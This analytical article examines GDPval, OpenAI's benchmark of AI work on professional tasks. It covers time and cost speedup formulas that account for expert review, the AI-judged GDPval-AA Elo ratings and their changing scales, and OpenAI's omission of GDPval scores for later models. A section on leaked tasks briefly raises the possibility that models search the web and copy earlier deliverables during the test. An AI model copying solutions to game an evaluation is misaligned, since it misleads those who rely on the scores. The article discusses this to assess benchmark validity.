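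Let H be the expert's time for the task, M the model's time, R the review time and w the win rate, which stands for the chance that the expert accepts the deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues compare three ways of working:

- With no review, the expert uses whatever the model produces, and the speedup is H/M.
- With one try, the expert reviews a single deliverable and does the whole task by hand if it falls short.
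- With repeated tries, the expert keeps requesting and reviewing new deliverables until one is good enough.

The average time with one try is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H.

For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39.0%, this gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, a speedup of 404/360 = 1.12. If the expert keeps retrying, they need 1/w attempts on average, so the time is (M + R)/w. For GPT-5, that is 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39. If the expert gives up after two attempts, the speedup is 1.21. The same formulas give the cost ratios if dollars replace minutes.

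| Model | Win rate | Speed, no review | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Cost, no review | Cost, one try | Cost, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

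The ratios without review are almost useless for judging which model helps most. GPT-4o has the highest ratios because it worked very quickly and cost about seven cents, but its work was poor, and it would have slowed experts down in both scenarios with review.

The price of running the model also hardly matters once people review its work. When GPT-5 gets one try, a task costs $307 on average, of which 76 cents is for running the model. Nearly all the rest is pay for reviewing and redoing the work, so the cost ratio would still be 1.18 if GPT-5 were free.

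### The win rate a model needs

Trying the model first saves time if T is less than H, which means

M + R + (1 − w)H < H, or w > (M + R)/H.

GPT-5 needs a win rate of about 28% (113.5/404) to break even on time and 24% to break even on cost. GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5% is less than half of what it would need to break even. Experts who tried GPT-4o once would have spent 464 minutes per task, an hour more than without it, and those who kept retrying until it succeeded would have spent more than 14 hours. o4-mini was barely above break-even.

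The same threshold determines whether to try again, because each new attempt takes M + R and has a chance w of saving the expert's H. Repeated tries therefore improve GPT-5's result and make GPT-4o's worse.

Review time also limits how much even a perfect model could help. If GPT-5 succeeded every time, experts would be 3.6 times as fast (404/113.5). Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a re-analysis of claims about time saved with AI, compares this limit to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the speedup of the whole. For experts to work 100 times as fast, the model's work and the expert's review would together have to take about four minutes.

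The published ratios are probably too favorable to the models, because the researchers calculated them from averages over all tasks. GPT-5 won most often on short tasks, so more of its failures were on long ones, which take the most time to redo. Whether it saves time overall depends on its win rate weighted by hours of expert work. If that was below 28%, GPT-5 would have slowed experts down overall, even though it succeeded in 39% of comparisons. An expert who gave it only the shorter tasks could still have saved time.

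The figures for repeated tries have a similar problem. If GPT-5 succeeded 58% of the time on half of the tasks and 20% on the other half, its average would still be 39%, but experts who always kept trying would need 382 minutes per task, not 291, and the speedup would fall from 1.39 to 1.06. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the figures understate the savings from using the model, because an expert would improve the request after each failure and review later attempts faster. Both effects seem real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

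### Which deliverables an expert would accept

The paper's 39.0% for GPT-5 appears to include ties. With the 35.5% for clear wins, one try would make experts 1.08 times as fast.

The formula should use the share of deliverables that are good enough to use, which neither rate measures. A professional reviewing a draft has no second version to compare it with. GPT-5 did much better by that standard. Other experts reviewed a sample of its losses and rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. Since GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, about 18% of all its deliverables would have been unusable, and trying GPT-5 once per task would have made experts 2.2 times as fast. This estimate is optimistic because it treats every deliverable that won or tied as usable. Some experts would also refuse to hand in acceptable work that is weaker than their own.

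The researchers also assume that an expert who rejects a deliverable starts from scratch, though many people would repair it instead. If repairs took half as long as the full task, one try with GPT-5 would make experts 1.7 times as fast, even at a win rate of 39%. The 1.12 figure therefore depends on fairly strict assumptions about both acceptance and repair.

### GPT-5.2: better but slower

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking did the tasks more than 11 times as fast as experts and at less than 1% of the cost. Its win rate was much higher than GPT-5's, but its raw speed advantage over experts was much smaller. If OpenAI still used 404 minutes and $361 per task for the experts, GPT-5.2 Thinking took up to 37 minutes per task, about eight times as long as GPT-5, and cost up to $3.61.

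OpenAI didn't explain the drop and said only that both estimates were based on "historical metrics". The model may have taken longer because it used more reasoning effort and new tools for making documents. Customers had little reason to mind the extra half-hour, because redoing a failed task takes much longer.

With the paper's other inputs and 37 minutes of model time, the scenarios give these speedups:

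| Model and measure | Value of w | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, clear wins | 35.5% | 1.08× | 1.26× |
| GPT-5, wins or ties | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, clear wins | 49.8% | 1.16× | 1.38× |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, wins or ties | 70.9% | 1.53× | 1.97× |

Counting ties as successes made little difference for GPT-5, which rarely tied, but a large one for GPT-5.2. One try with GPT-5.2 saves about 14% of the expert's time if only clear wins count, and about 35% if ties count too. It is about 1.3 times cheaper with clear wins and 1.9 times cheaper with wins or ties. Including ties is more sensible here, because most people would accept work as good as an experienced colleague's.

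These speedups count the model's running time as time the expert loses, which is true only if the expert waits for the model to finish. That assumption made little difference when a run took 4.5 minutes, but an expert can do other work during a 37-minute run. Without the waiting time, the speedup from one try is 1.8x if wins and ties both count, and 1.3x if only clear wins do.

Review takes up a larger share of the expert's time as models improve. When the expert tries the model once and a win or tie counts as success, review accounts for 30% of the total time with GPT-5 and 41% with GPT-5.2. This fits Brand and Burnham's prediction that workers will spend a larger share of their time checking AI output.

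### The estimate for GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* lists token prices but doesn't compare the model's speed or cost with the experts'. Ethan Mollick posted his own estimate on X on the day of the release, March 5, 2026. According to Blockchain News's summary, he calculated that GPT-5.4 would save an average of 4 hours 38 minutes on a seven-hour task, assuming an 82% success rate and one hour to evaluate the result.

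The average saving with one try is wH − (M + R). With Mollick's inputs, wH is 0.82 × 420, or 344 minutes. Subtracting an hour of review leaves 284 minutes, so his figure of 278 implies about six minutes for writing the request and running the model. Blockchain News reports that the estimate takes retries into account, but if experts retried until the model succeeded, the same inputs would save about 340 minutes.

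The hour of review is the weakest assumption. It probably comes from the main text of the GDPval paper, which puts grading at over an hour per comparison. But the paper's scenarios use 109 minutes, based on the first time each grader saw a task. The longer figure is more realistic for someone who delegates a task and reviews it once, because they haven't graded the same task before. With 109 minutes, the saving falls to about 3 hours 50 minutes. If GPT-5.4 also took 37 minutes and the expert waited for it, it would be about 3 hours 20 minutes.

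Mollick had made a similar estimate in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, when GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's newest model. He combined a 72% success rate with an hour of evaluation and concluded that an expert would save three hours on a seven-hour task. The two estimates differ by 98 minutes, but the ten-point increase in success rate accounts for only 42 of them. The earlier estimate must therefore include roughly an hour for prompting and waiting, compared with six minutes in the later one. More than half of the apparent progress between the two models comes from this change.

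He also explained which tasks are worth delegating. If a task takes an hour and checking the answer takes half an hour, the model has to succeed more than half the time for delegating to save time. If the task takes ten hours, spending several hours working with the model can save time even at a modest success rate. This follows from the break-even formula only if the win rate w stays the same as tasks get longer, and on GDPval it fell.

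### Costs the scenarios leave out

One try with GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task, but that figure leaves out several steps that could take up all the time saved. The longest may be writing a request as detailed as GDPval's, which M excludes because it covers only the model's response time. An expert who does the task alone doesn't have to write one. If writing the request took 20 minutes, nearly half of the saving would be gone.

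Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which they say can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic, which is about 1.8% of all its deliverables. Lijo proposes weighing such errors against time saved by dividing the minutes saved per task by the increase in the share of deliverables sent out with an error. The result is the loss per error, in minutes, above which using the model is no longer worthwhile.

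GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task and makes a catastrophic mistake in 1.8% of tasks, so it saves about 40 hours for each such mistake. If reviewers missed all of these mistakes, and experts working alone never made one, the time saved would be worth it only if a mistake did less damage, on average, than losing 40 hours of work. If reviewers caught nine out of ten, the threshold would be about 400 hours. A badly designed slide does far less damage than losing even 40 hours of work, but a wrong diagnosis could easily do more than losing 400.

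Other omissions make the model look worse than it should. A supervisor often reviews a professional's work too, but the researchers didn't count that time. If human deliverables also needed a 109-minute review, one try with GPT-5 would give a speedup of 1.20. The researchers also ignored the possibility that the expert's own deliverable wasn't good enough.

The 404-minute average could be too high or too low, because the experts may have misjudged their own times. GPT-5's speed advantage with one try would disappear if the true average were below 291 minutes, 28% less than reported. But using the higher average of 9.5 hours in the paper's table for the gold subset would raise the speedup to 1.24. The researchers don't explain why the two averages differ.

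The comparisons use median wages, which the researchers say probably understate what the experts cost, because OpenAI selected them for their experience. A higher wage would increase the 474-fold cost advantage without review. It would leave the 1.18-fold advantage with review almost unchanged, because the costs of doing the task and reviewing it would rise in the same proportion, unless the reviewer earns more than the person who would otherwise do the task.

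### Time savings when experts use AI

The scenarios combine separate measurements of models and people. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Stanford, comes closest to a direct test on the same tasks. For each of the 220 published tasks, it compared a deliverable by an expert working alone with one by an expert using AI, and recorded how long each took. The time with AI includes prompting, waiting, review and correction.

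Experts using AI took about 23% less time, in an average weighted toward occupations that contribute more to GDP. That makes them 1.3 times as fast, which is between the two estimates for one try with GPT-5.2. But the study has only five tasks per occupation, and Zeinali and colleagues have not yet tested whether their results hold for other work. The time saved also depends on the models and tools these experts used.

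Some evidence suggests that AI also improved the experts' work. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched or beat the deliverables made with AI only about half as often as those made without it. If that reflects real quality, the time saved understates the benefit. However, the judge was an AI model that agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons in a check, and it may prefer the style of AI-assisted work.

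Zeinali and colleagues also estimate that GLM 5.2 working alone saves 1.64 hours (98 minutes) of expert time per task. Whenever the model wins or ties, they count the expert's time minus the model's as saved, and they subtract nothing for review. If reviewing each deliverable took 109 minutes, OpenAI's figure, the saving would disappear. The two studies weight tasks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that the saving depends heavily on whether someone has to check the work.

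*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test on auditors' workpapers, has the same gap. The AI agents' median running times were between 7 and 12 minutes, against estimates of 2 to 12 hours for human auditors, a raw advantage of somewhere between 10 and 100 times. The human estimates leave out senior review and corrections, so the paper warns that the figures don't establish equivalent savings in practice.

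Experiments in programming have produced conflicting results. Lijo cites one in which developers using GitHub's Copilot finished a bounded task in 56% less time, and another, by METR, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025. Lijo re-analysed METR's data on 246 issues and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how the times are averaged. Developers did each issue either with AI or without it, so the share of issues on which AI saved time could be anywhere from 3% to 82%. These results are a poor guide to newer models and other occupations, but they show that skilled people can take longer to finish their work when they use a fast tool.

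Some surveys of office workers cover the time spent checking and correcting AI output. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports a study by the software company Foxit, in which users believed AI saved them 3 hours 36 minutes a week and said they spent 3 hours 50 minutes reviewing its output. Executives reported saving 4 hours 36 minutes and spending 4 hours 20 minutes on checks. The Next Web's *AI is saving workers hours a week* reports a survey by the software company Workday, in which nearly 40% of the time saved went into rework. OpenAI was more positive in December, writing that the average user of ChatGPT's enterprise version reports saving 40 to 60 minutes a day.

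All of these surveys rely on self-reports and were published by companies that sell software. The Foxit figures are especially hard to interpret because people may have already allowed for review when they estimated the time saved, in which case subtracting the review time would count it twice. The surveys are decent evidence that checking takes a lot of time, but they can't show whether AI saves time overall.

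### Faster review and missed errors

The 109 minutes of checking could fall as models improve. In Lijo's mathematical model, the time a worker should spend checking depends on how often the AI makes mistakes, how long they take to find and fix, and what they cost if missed. Each tenfold drop in the error rate shortens the checking by the same number of minutes, until the error rate is so low that checking is no longer worth the time.

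In Lijo's example, an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to fix, but wastes 600 minutes if nobody catches it. Checking therefore saves time only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below that threshold, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. A high GDPval score can't replace this test, because a deliverable can beat the expert's and still contain a mistake.

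Better tools could speed up review even if models don't improve. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With a standard, wordy display of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

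AI models can do some of the reviewing too. *FinancialAuditBench* includes 45 tasks in which models had to fix the errors in a completed workpaper without changing the correct parts. All ten models raised the average score, but some workpapers got worse. A first check by AI could save an expert time, though the expert would still have to look for errors that the AI missed or introduced.

Measuring only time can reward people for not checking the AI's work. Lijo describes two analysts who use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft unchecked and finishes in six minutes, with both errors still in it. Lijo also cites an experiment in which management consultants did a task chosen to be hard for the AI. Those who used it were faster than the others but 19 percentage points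 less likely to be right.

Lijo also tested the effect of misplaced trust by asking an AI model to check short briefs, each containing nine figures, against companies' financial filings. When told that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief than when given the true error rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. Lijo points out that the experiment doesn't directly show how people behave. But OpenAI's scenarios assume that reviewers recognize every deliverable that isn't good enough, and reviewers who trust a model too much will save more time than the formula predicts while letting more errors through.

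## Running the tasks outside OpenAI: GDPval-AA

On December 10, 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched its own version of GDPval. GDPval-AA uses the 220 tasks OpenAI published, but AI models grade the work by comparing each model's deliverable with another model's instead of an expert's. Each model receives a rating, such as 1866, instead of a percentage. Because the firm doesn't need professionals to grade the work, it can test far more models than OpenAI has. By July 2026, its table had more than 300 entries, with different effort settings of the same model listed separately.

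### How a model does the tasks

Every model works inside Stirrup, an open-source control program that Artificial Analysis introduced on the same day (*Stirrup*, 2025). For each task, Stirrup opens a fresh Linux environment with the reference files and a large collection of software, based on the list in the GDPval paper. The model can run commands and code, search the web, open web pages and, if it can process images, view image files. It gets up to 250 turns, each made up of one message and any tools it uses. It finishes by naming the files to submit, or it can give up and state a reason. Each model does each task once, whereas OpenAI allowed three attempts in September 2025.

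In one task, the model has to draw a stage plot for a touring band. The plot must be a one-page PDF that shows where the five musicians stand and where their microphones, amplifiers and monitors go, with numbered lists of the inputs and outputs. A judge then gets the request, any reference files and two models' plots, labelled A and B at random, and decides which better responds to the task.

According to Artificial Analysis, the judges are currently GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. A randomly chosen judge decides each comparison, except that Gemini always judges tasks with audio or video. The judge sees documents only as extracted text and images, so it can't change an input in a spreadsheet to see whether the totals respond, as an expert can.

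Giving every model the same tools avoids the unequal setups used for OpenAI's first results. The test still isn't neutral, because some models may work better in their makers' own products than in Stirrup.

The AI judges are the bigger weakness. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about 66% of the time, and Artificial Analysis gives no comparable figure for its own panel. Models may also favour work from their own family, though the rankings show no obvious sign of this. The only judge in the first version was a Google model, yet models from Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest. In late November 2026, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot held second and third place, although neither has a model on the panel. OpenAI, which does have one, was not in the top 15.

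### What a rating means

GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If one model is rated d points above another, its expected share of wins against that model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a tie counted as half a win for each side. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 100 points give 64%, 200 points give 76% and 400 points give 91%. Only gaps have a meaning. Adding 500 points to every rating would change none of the predictions, so the firm has to fix one entry at an arbitrary value, called the anchor, to set the level of the scale.

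The firm first compares each new model with a wide range of opponents. It then concentrates on opponents with similar ratings, because a match between a very strong and a very weak model gives little information. Finally, it calculates the ratings that make all the observed verdicts most likely.

Since September 2026, this calculation has also allowed for unreliable judges, with a method called Crowd-BT. In the standard form of that method, a judge of reliability q picks the favourite with probability

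qp + (1 − q)(1 − p),

where p is the expected share from the Elo formula. With q at 0.9 and a gap of 100 points, the favourite wins 61% of the actual verdicts, not 64%. The same verdicts therefore produce wider gaps than before.

GDPval-AA's rating ranks models against each other. It can show that a model has reached parity with experts only if human work is among the entries, and in the current version it apparently isn't. The firm says every comparison is between two submissions "each created by a different model", and the anchor is also a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A model could therefore top the ranking even if every expert did better work, although VentureBeat called GDPval-AA "the new benchmark testing whether AI can do your job" when it joined the firm's overall index in January 2026.

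### Changes of scale

The second version did have a human reference point, which lasted less than four months. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June that it had set human performance at 1000, but didn't explain whose deliverables represented the humans. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, OpenAI's release of the gold subset consists of the requests and reference files, so the human deliverables would have had to come from somewhere else.

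| Version | Introduced | Judge | Turn limit | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2025 | One Gemini model | 100 | Not human work |
| 2 | June 2026 | Panel of three models | 250 | Human performance at 1000 |
| 2.1 | September 2026 | Panel of three models | 250 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max effort) at 1600 |

The firm also made smaller changes. When Google retired the first Gemini judge, the firm replaced it with a newer one. In early September it changed how it selects comparisons for version 2 and re-anchored the ratings. Later that month it updated all three judges.

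Ratings from different versions can't be compared. Claude Opus 4.8 had 1890 points on the first scale and 1638 on the second, and GPT-5.5 had 1769 and 1531, though neither model had become worse. The gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 121 points to 107, so Opus 4.8's expected share of wins against GPT-5.5 was about two thirds on both scales. Similarly, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported 1861 points for Claude Opus 5 on version 2, and the model had 1730 on version 2.1 in November.

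Ratings also change within a version as new models join. Claude Fable 5 had 1818 points when version 2 started and roughly 1756 in July, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*.

### Ratings on the first scale

The first version is the best for comparison with OpenAI's results because it includes most of the models that OpenAI's experts graded. These ratings come from a copy of the table that systems-analysis.ru made on July 1, 2026, and their margins of error are roughly 25 to 40 points. The last column has OpenAI's scores where they exist.

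| Model | GDPval-AA, version 1 | OpenAI's wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 1890 | |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1769 | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 1753 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 1674 | 83.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 (open weights) | 1668 | |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (medium) | 1658 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 1619 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1452 | 59.6% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1294 | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 348 | 12.4% |

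The two rankings of the six models with both scores are the same except that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 swap places. The AI judges' comparisons also show a large difference between models that would be hard to tell apart by their win rates against people. Claude Opus 4.8 is 438 points above Claude Opus 4.5, which is about half a year older, so it would be expected to win 93% of comparisons between them. Comparing models with each other avoids the problem with OpenAI's scale, which has little room left above 85%.

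### Where the judges and the experts disagree

OpenAI's experts put GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 by 2.7 points, while the AI judges put Claude ahead by 79 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 61% of comparisons. Chance could explain the small gap in OpenAI's results. Different tools are another likely reason the results disagree. OpenAI had given its earlier models custom skills, whereas in Stirrup, GPT-5.4 had only the tools every other model had.

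There is less disagreement about GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 than people thought at the time. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 ahead by 11 percentage points. On GDPval-AA, it led by 1474 to 1410 in a copy from December 2025 on gdpval.pages.dev's *GDPval Leaderboard* (2025), and that lead of 64 points looked small. A score p against the experts can be converted into a distance from them on the Elo scale with the formula

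400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

That puts GPT-5.2 ahead of the experts by 155 points and Claude ahead of them by 68, a gap of 87. The figure is rough because it counts ties as full wins, but it is within GDPval-AA's margins of error at the time, about 50 points for each model.

The largest disagreement is over GPT-4o. OpenAI's scores imply that GPT-5 is about 260 points better than GPT-4o, while GDPval-AA puts the gap at 946. GPT-4o seems to do very little work in Stirrup. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reports that on the current version of the test, it produced the fewest tokens (pieces of text) of any model, at 268,000 in total. That is about 1,200 tokens per task, or less than a thousand words, including any code. GPT-4o predates models that routinely work through long series of steps with tools, so its low rating probably reflects weakness at this kind of work as well as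 poor deliverables.

### How far above the experts?

In version 2, which anchors scores to human performance, models led people by much more than OpenAI's graders had found. GPT-5.5 scored 1531 points, 531 above human performance, which implies that it should win about 95% of comparisons with experts. OpenAI's figure of 84.9% corresponds to a lead of at most 300 points, with every tie counted as a win. Claude Fable 5's 1818 points would imply a 99% win rate.

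Several differences could contribute to this. Experts often disagree, which pulls win rates towards 50%, while AI judges may be more consistent. The firm also prefers to match models with similar ratings, so the rating gap between the best models and the humans probably depends on a chain of comparisons between models in the middle. Small errors can add up along that chain.

Neither explanation works for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost about 245 points between the first scale and the second. With the same loss, GPT-5 would have scored about 1050, slightly more than the humans. But OpenAI's experts preferred the human deliverable in 61% of GPT-5's comparisons. Noise can make a lead look smaller, but it can't systematically reverse a clear one. It seems more likely that the AI judges rated AI work higher than the experts did, or that the firm's human deliverables were weaker than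 OpenAI's. The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that all models shifted by the same amount, and GPT-5 may have produced better files in Stirrup than in OpenAI's setup. Even so, the 1000-point line in version 2 is poor evidence of when models reached parity.

### The ratings in late 2026

These are selected entries from the top 15 on version 2.1 in late November 2026, as listed by Artificial Analysis:

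| Model | Company | Released | Rating | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | September | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full (max) | Meta | October | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | October | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | September | 1838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Anthropic | November | 1830 | ±27 |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | November | 1809 | ±24 |
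| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Anthropic | September | 1767 | ±18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max) | DeepSeek | October | 1746 | ±21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Google | October | 1733 | ±24 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | Anthropic | July | 1730 | ±18 |

The first three models are practically tied. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, by 10 points, so it would be expected to win 51% of comparisons between them. The effort setting makes a larger difference, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated 96 points higher at its maximum setting than one step below it, and Claude Fable 5.2 rated 77 points higher. The entries for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and the Claude Fable series include a "fallback", a second model that can take over, so they don't always measure a single model.

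GPT-6.2 Astra is not in the top 15, so it either had no rating yet or was rated 1730 or lower. Artificial Analysis ranked it second on its overall Intelligence Index in mid-November, but the firm had already dropped GDPval-AA from that index.

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done surprisingly badly. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported on September 3 that the model scored about 80 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on version 2, which means GPT-5.6 Sol would win about 61% of comparisons between the two.

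The same article suggests why. On AA-Briefcase, another of the firm's tests of office work, which rates analysis and presentation separately, GPT-6 Astra improved in analysis but got worse in presentation. A GDPval-AA judge gives one overall verdict, so plainer documents could have lowered GPT-6 Astra's score more than better analysis raised it.

### GDPval-AA in product launches

Anthropic used GDPval-AA soon after it appeared. *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, says the firm worked with Anthropic to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The results came out on launch day, February 5. Claude scored 1606 points, nearly 150 more than GPT-5.2, and coverage of the launch cited the gap as evidence that Claude was better at financial and legal work.

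Early access helps buyers by giving them an outside result on the day a model is released. It also lets a developer see its rating before deciding how much to advertise it. The firm says it conducts all its evaluations independently, and nothing suggests that Anthropic influenced the grading.

The announcement expressed the gap as a win rate of about 70% against GPT-5.2, which is an estimate of how often AI judges would prefer Claude's work to GPT-5.2's. This is easy to confuse with OpenAI's 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which is the share of comparisons with human experts that GPT-5.2 won or tied.

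GDPval-AA ratings are sometimes labeled as GDPval scores. The copy of the ratings on gdpval.pages.dev is called "GDPval Leaderboard" and described as one that "builds on the official OpenAI GDPval framework", but its numbers are Elo ratings from Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis also wrote on its own *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* that Claude Opus 4.8 scored "the highest on GDPval with a score of 1890". OpenAI has never graded models on this scale, so a four-digit GDPval score almost certainly comes from GDPval-AA.

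### Faulty files and leaked tasks

Re-running the tasks revealed that several of the Microsoft Office reference files had missing or malformed internal data, which kept the free office program LibreOffice from opening them. Artificial Analysis repaired the files without changing their text, slides or layout. The faults may not have affected people who used Microsoft Office, but a model working in Linux with the unrepaired files could have lost a comparison because it couldn't read them. Anyone else who re-runs the tasks should check for these faults before attributing a loss to the model's ability.

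More seriously, developers may have trained their models on the tasks, which have been public since September 2025. Memorizing the answers, the usual form of this problem, is less likely here because GDPval has no answer key. But a developer could train a model on the 220 tasks by rewarding deliverables that an AI judge rates highly. GDPval-AA is especially vulnerable because the firm publishes its control program and names its judges.

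Artificial Analysis clearly worries about such training in general. In September 2026, it increased the weight of tests with private data in its index "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In the next update, the firm listed GDPval-AA among the tests without a private set. GDPval-AA's weight had fallen from 20% of the index in June to 10%, and the firm removed the test in October. AA-Briefcase, whose tasks are private, replaced it as the largest test of office work.

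The ratings show little sign of leakage. If developers had trained on the public tasks, newer models should have improved more on GDPval-AA than on private tests of similar work. But Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Fable 5 by 146 points on AA-Briefcase, a private test, and by a little over 100 on GDPval-AA. GPT-6 Astra gained about 80 points over its predecessor on AA-Briefcase but lost points on GDPval-AA. These are only two models, though, and AA-Briefcase also differs from GDPval-AA in having much longer projects with thousands of files.

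Models can also search the web during the test, so they could find and copy the earlier models' deliverables that the firm displays, including work on the stage plot. For a programming test called FrontierCode, the firm scans each run for signs that the model looked up the solution and gives such runs a zero, but it mentions no similar check in its description of GDPval-AA. The firm displays only a few examples, so copying them could hardly change a rating based on 220 tasks.

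Leakage could also inflate OpenAI's own scores, because its published win rates come from the same public tasks. The company could test for this directly by having experts grade a model on some of the 1,100 tasks it has kept private and comparing the result with the model's score on the 220 public ones. A clearly higher score on the public tasks would suggest leakage, provided that a model from before their release showed no such difference.

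## After April 2026: GPT-6 without a GDPval score, and the debate over the measure

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September without announcing a GDPval win rate for either. GPT-5.5's 84.9%, from April, appears to be the last score graded by human experts that the company published with a new model. In September 2025, OpenAI had presented GDPval as part of an effort to "transparently communicate progress" on how AI can help people in the real world.

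### The scores OpenAI published instead

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) includes results on GDPval-AA, the version of GDPval that Artificial Analysis runs with AI judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 1748 points, 254 more than GPT-5.5. That gap means Sol should win about 81% of comparisons between the two. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than Sol, practically a tie.

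These ratings can't replace the experts' verdicts. In the same row, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 962 points, slightly below the 1000 that represented human performance, but OpenAI's experts had judged its work at least as good as a professional's in 67.3% of comparisons. Either the AI judges rated Gemini's work more harshly than the experts did, or Gemini did worse with Artificial Analysis's tools.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI left out the AI-judged rating too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page, has neither version of GDPval. This table shows some of the work tests from the three launches, with a dash where OpenAI gave no score:

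| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins or ties | 84.9% | – | – |
| GDPval-AA, version 2 | 1494 | 1748 | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 46.9% | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | 12.9% | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| BrowseComp | 84.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Management consulting (internal) | 31.3% | 43.2% | – |
| Data science (internal) | – | 30.5% | 40.9% |

Agents' Last Exam is the closest to GDPval in breadth, covering long professional workflows in 55 fields. Some of the other tests listed under "Professional" on the Astra page are much narrower, such as one of computer-aided design and one of reading printed string quartet scores, on which the model improved from 0.19 to 0.84. A week later, OpenAI published a page for business customers, also called *GPT-6 Astra*, which described the model as the world's best for complex work. It supported this claim with customers'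 experiences and cost comparisons, and again gave no GDPval score.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* used the slogan "A new standard for professional work." Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) cites three work tests: Agents' Last Exam, where the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra; Harvey LAB-AA, which tests legal assignments; and LifeVal. The article doesn't mention GDPval.

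In September 2025, OpenAI said it planned to create more robust tests than GDPval, covering more industries and interactive workflows, according to BusinessGhana's reprint of the TechCrunch article. The Astra launch page doesn't announce a new version of GDPval. In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and Patel wrote in *GDPx*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that they had yet to see a worthy successor.

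### The "AGI era"

The missing score attracted attention because of what OpenAI said about Astra. The company's charter defines AGI as a "highly autonomous" system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the September 3 press briefing with the words in its title. Brockman was more tentative elsewhere in the briefing, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there", and the launch page doesn't use the phrase "AGI era".

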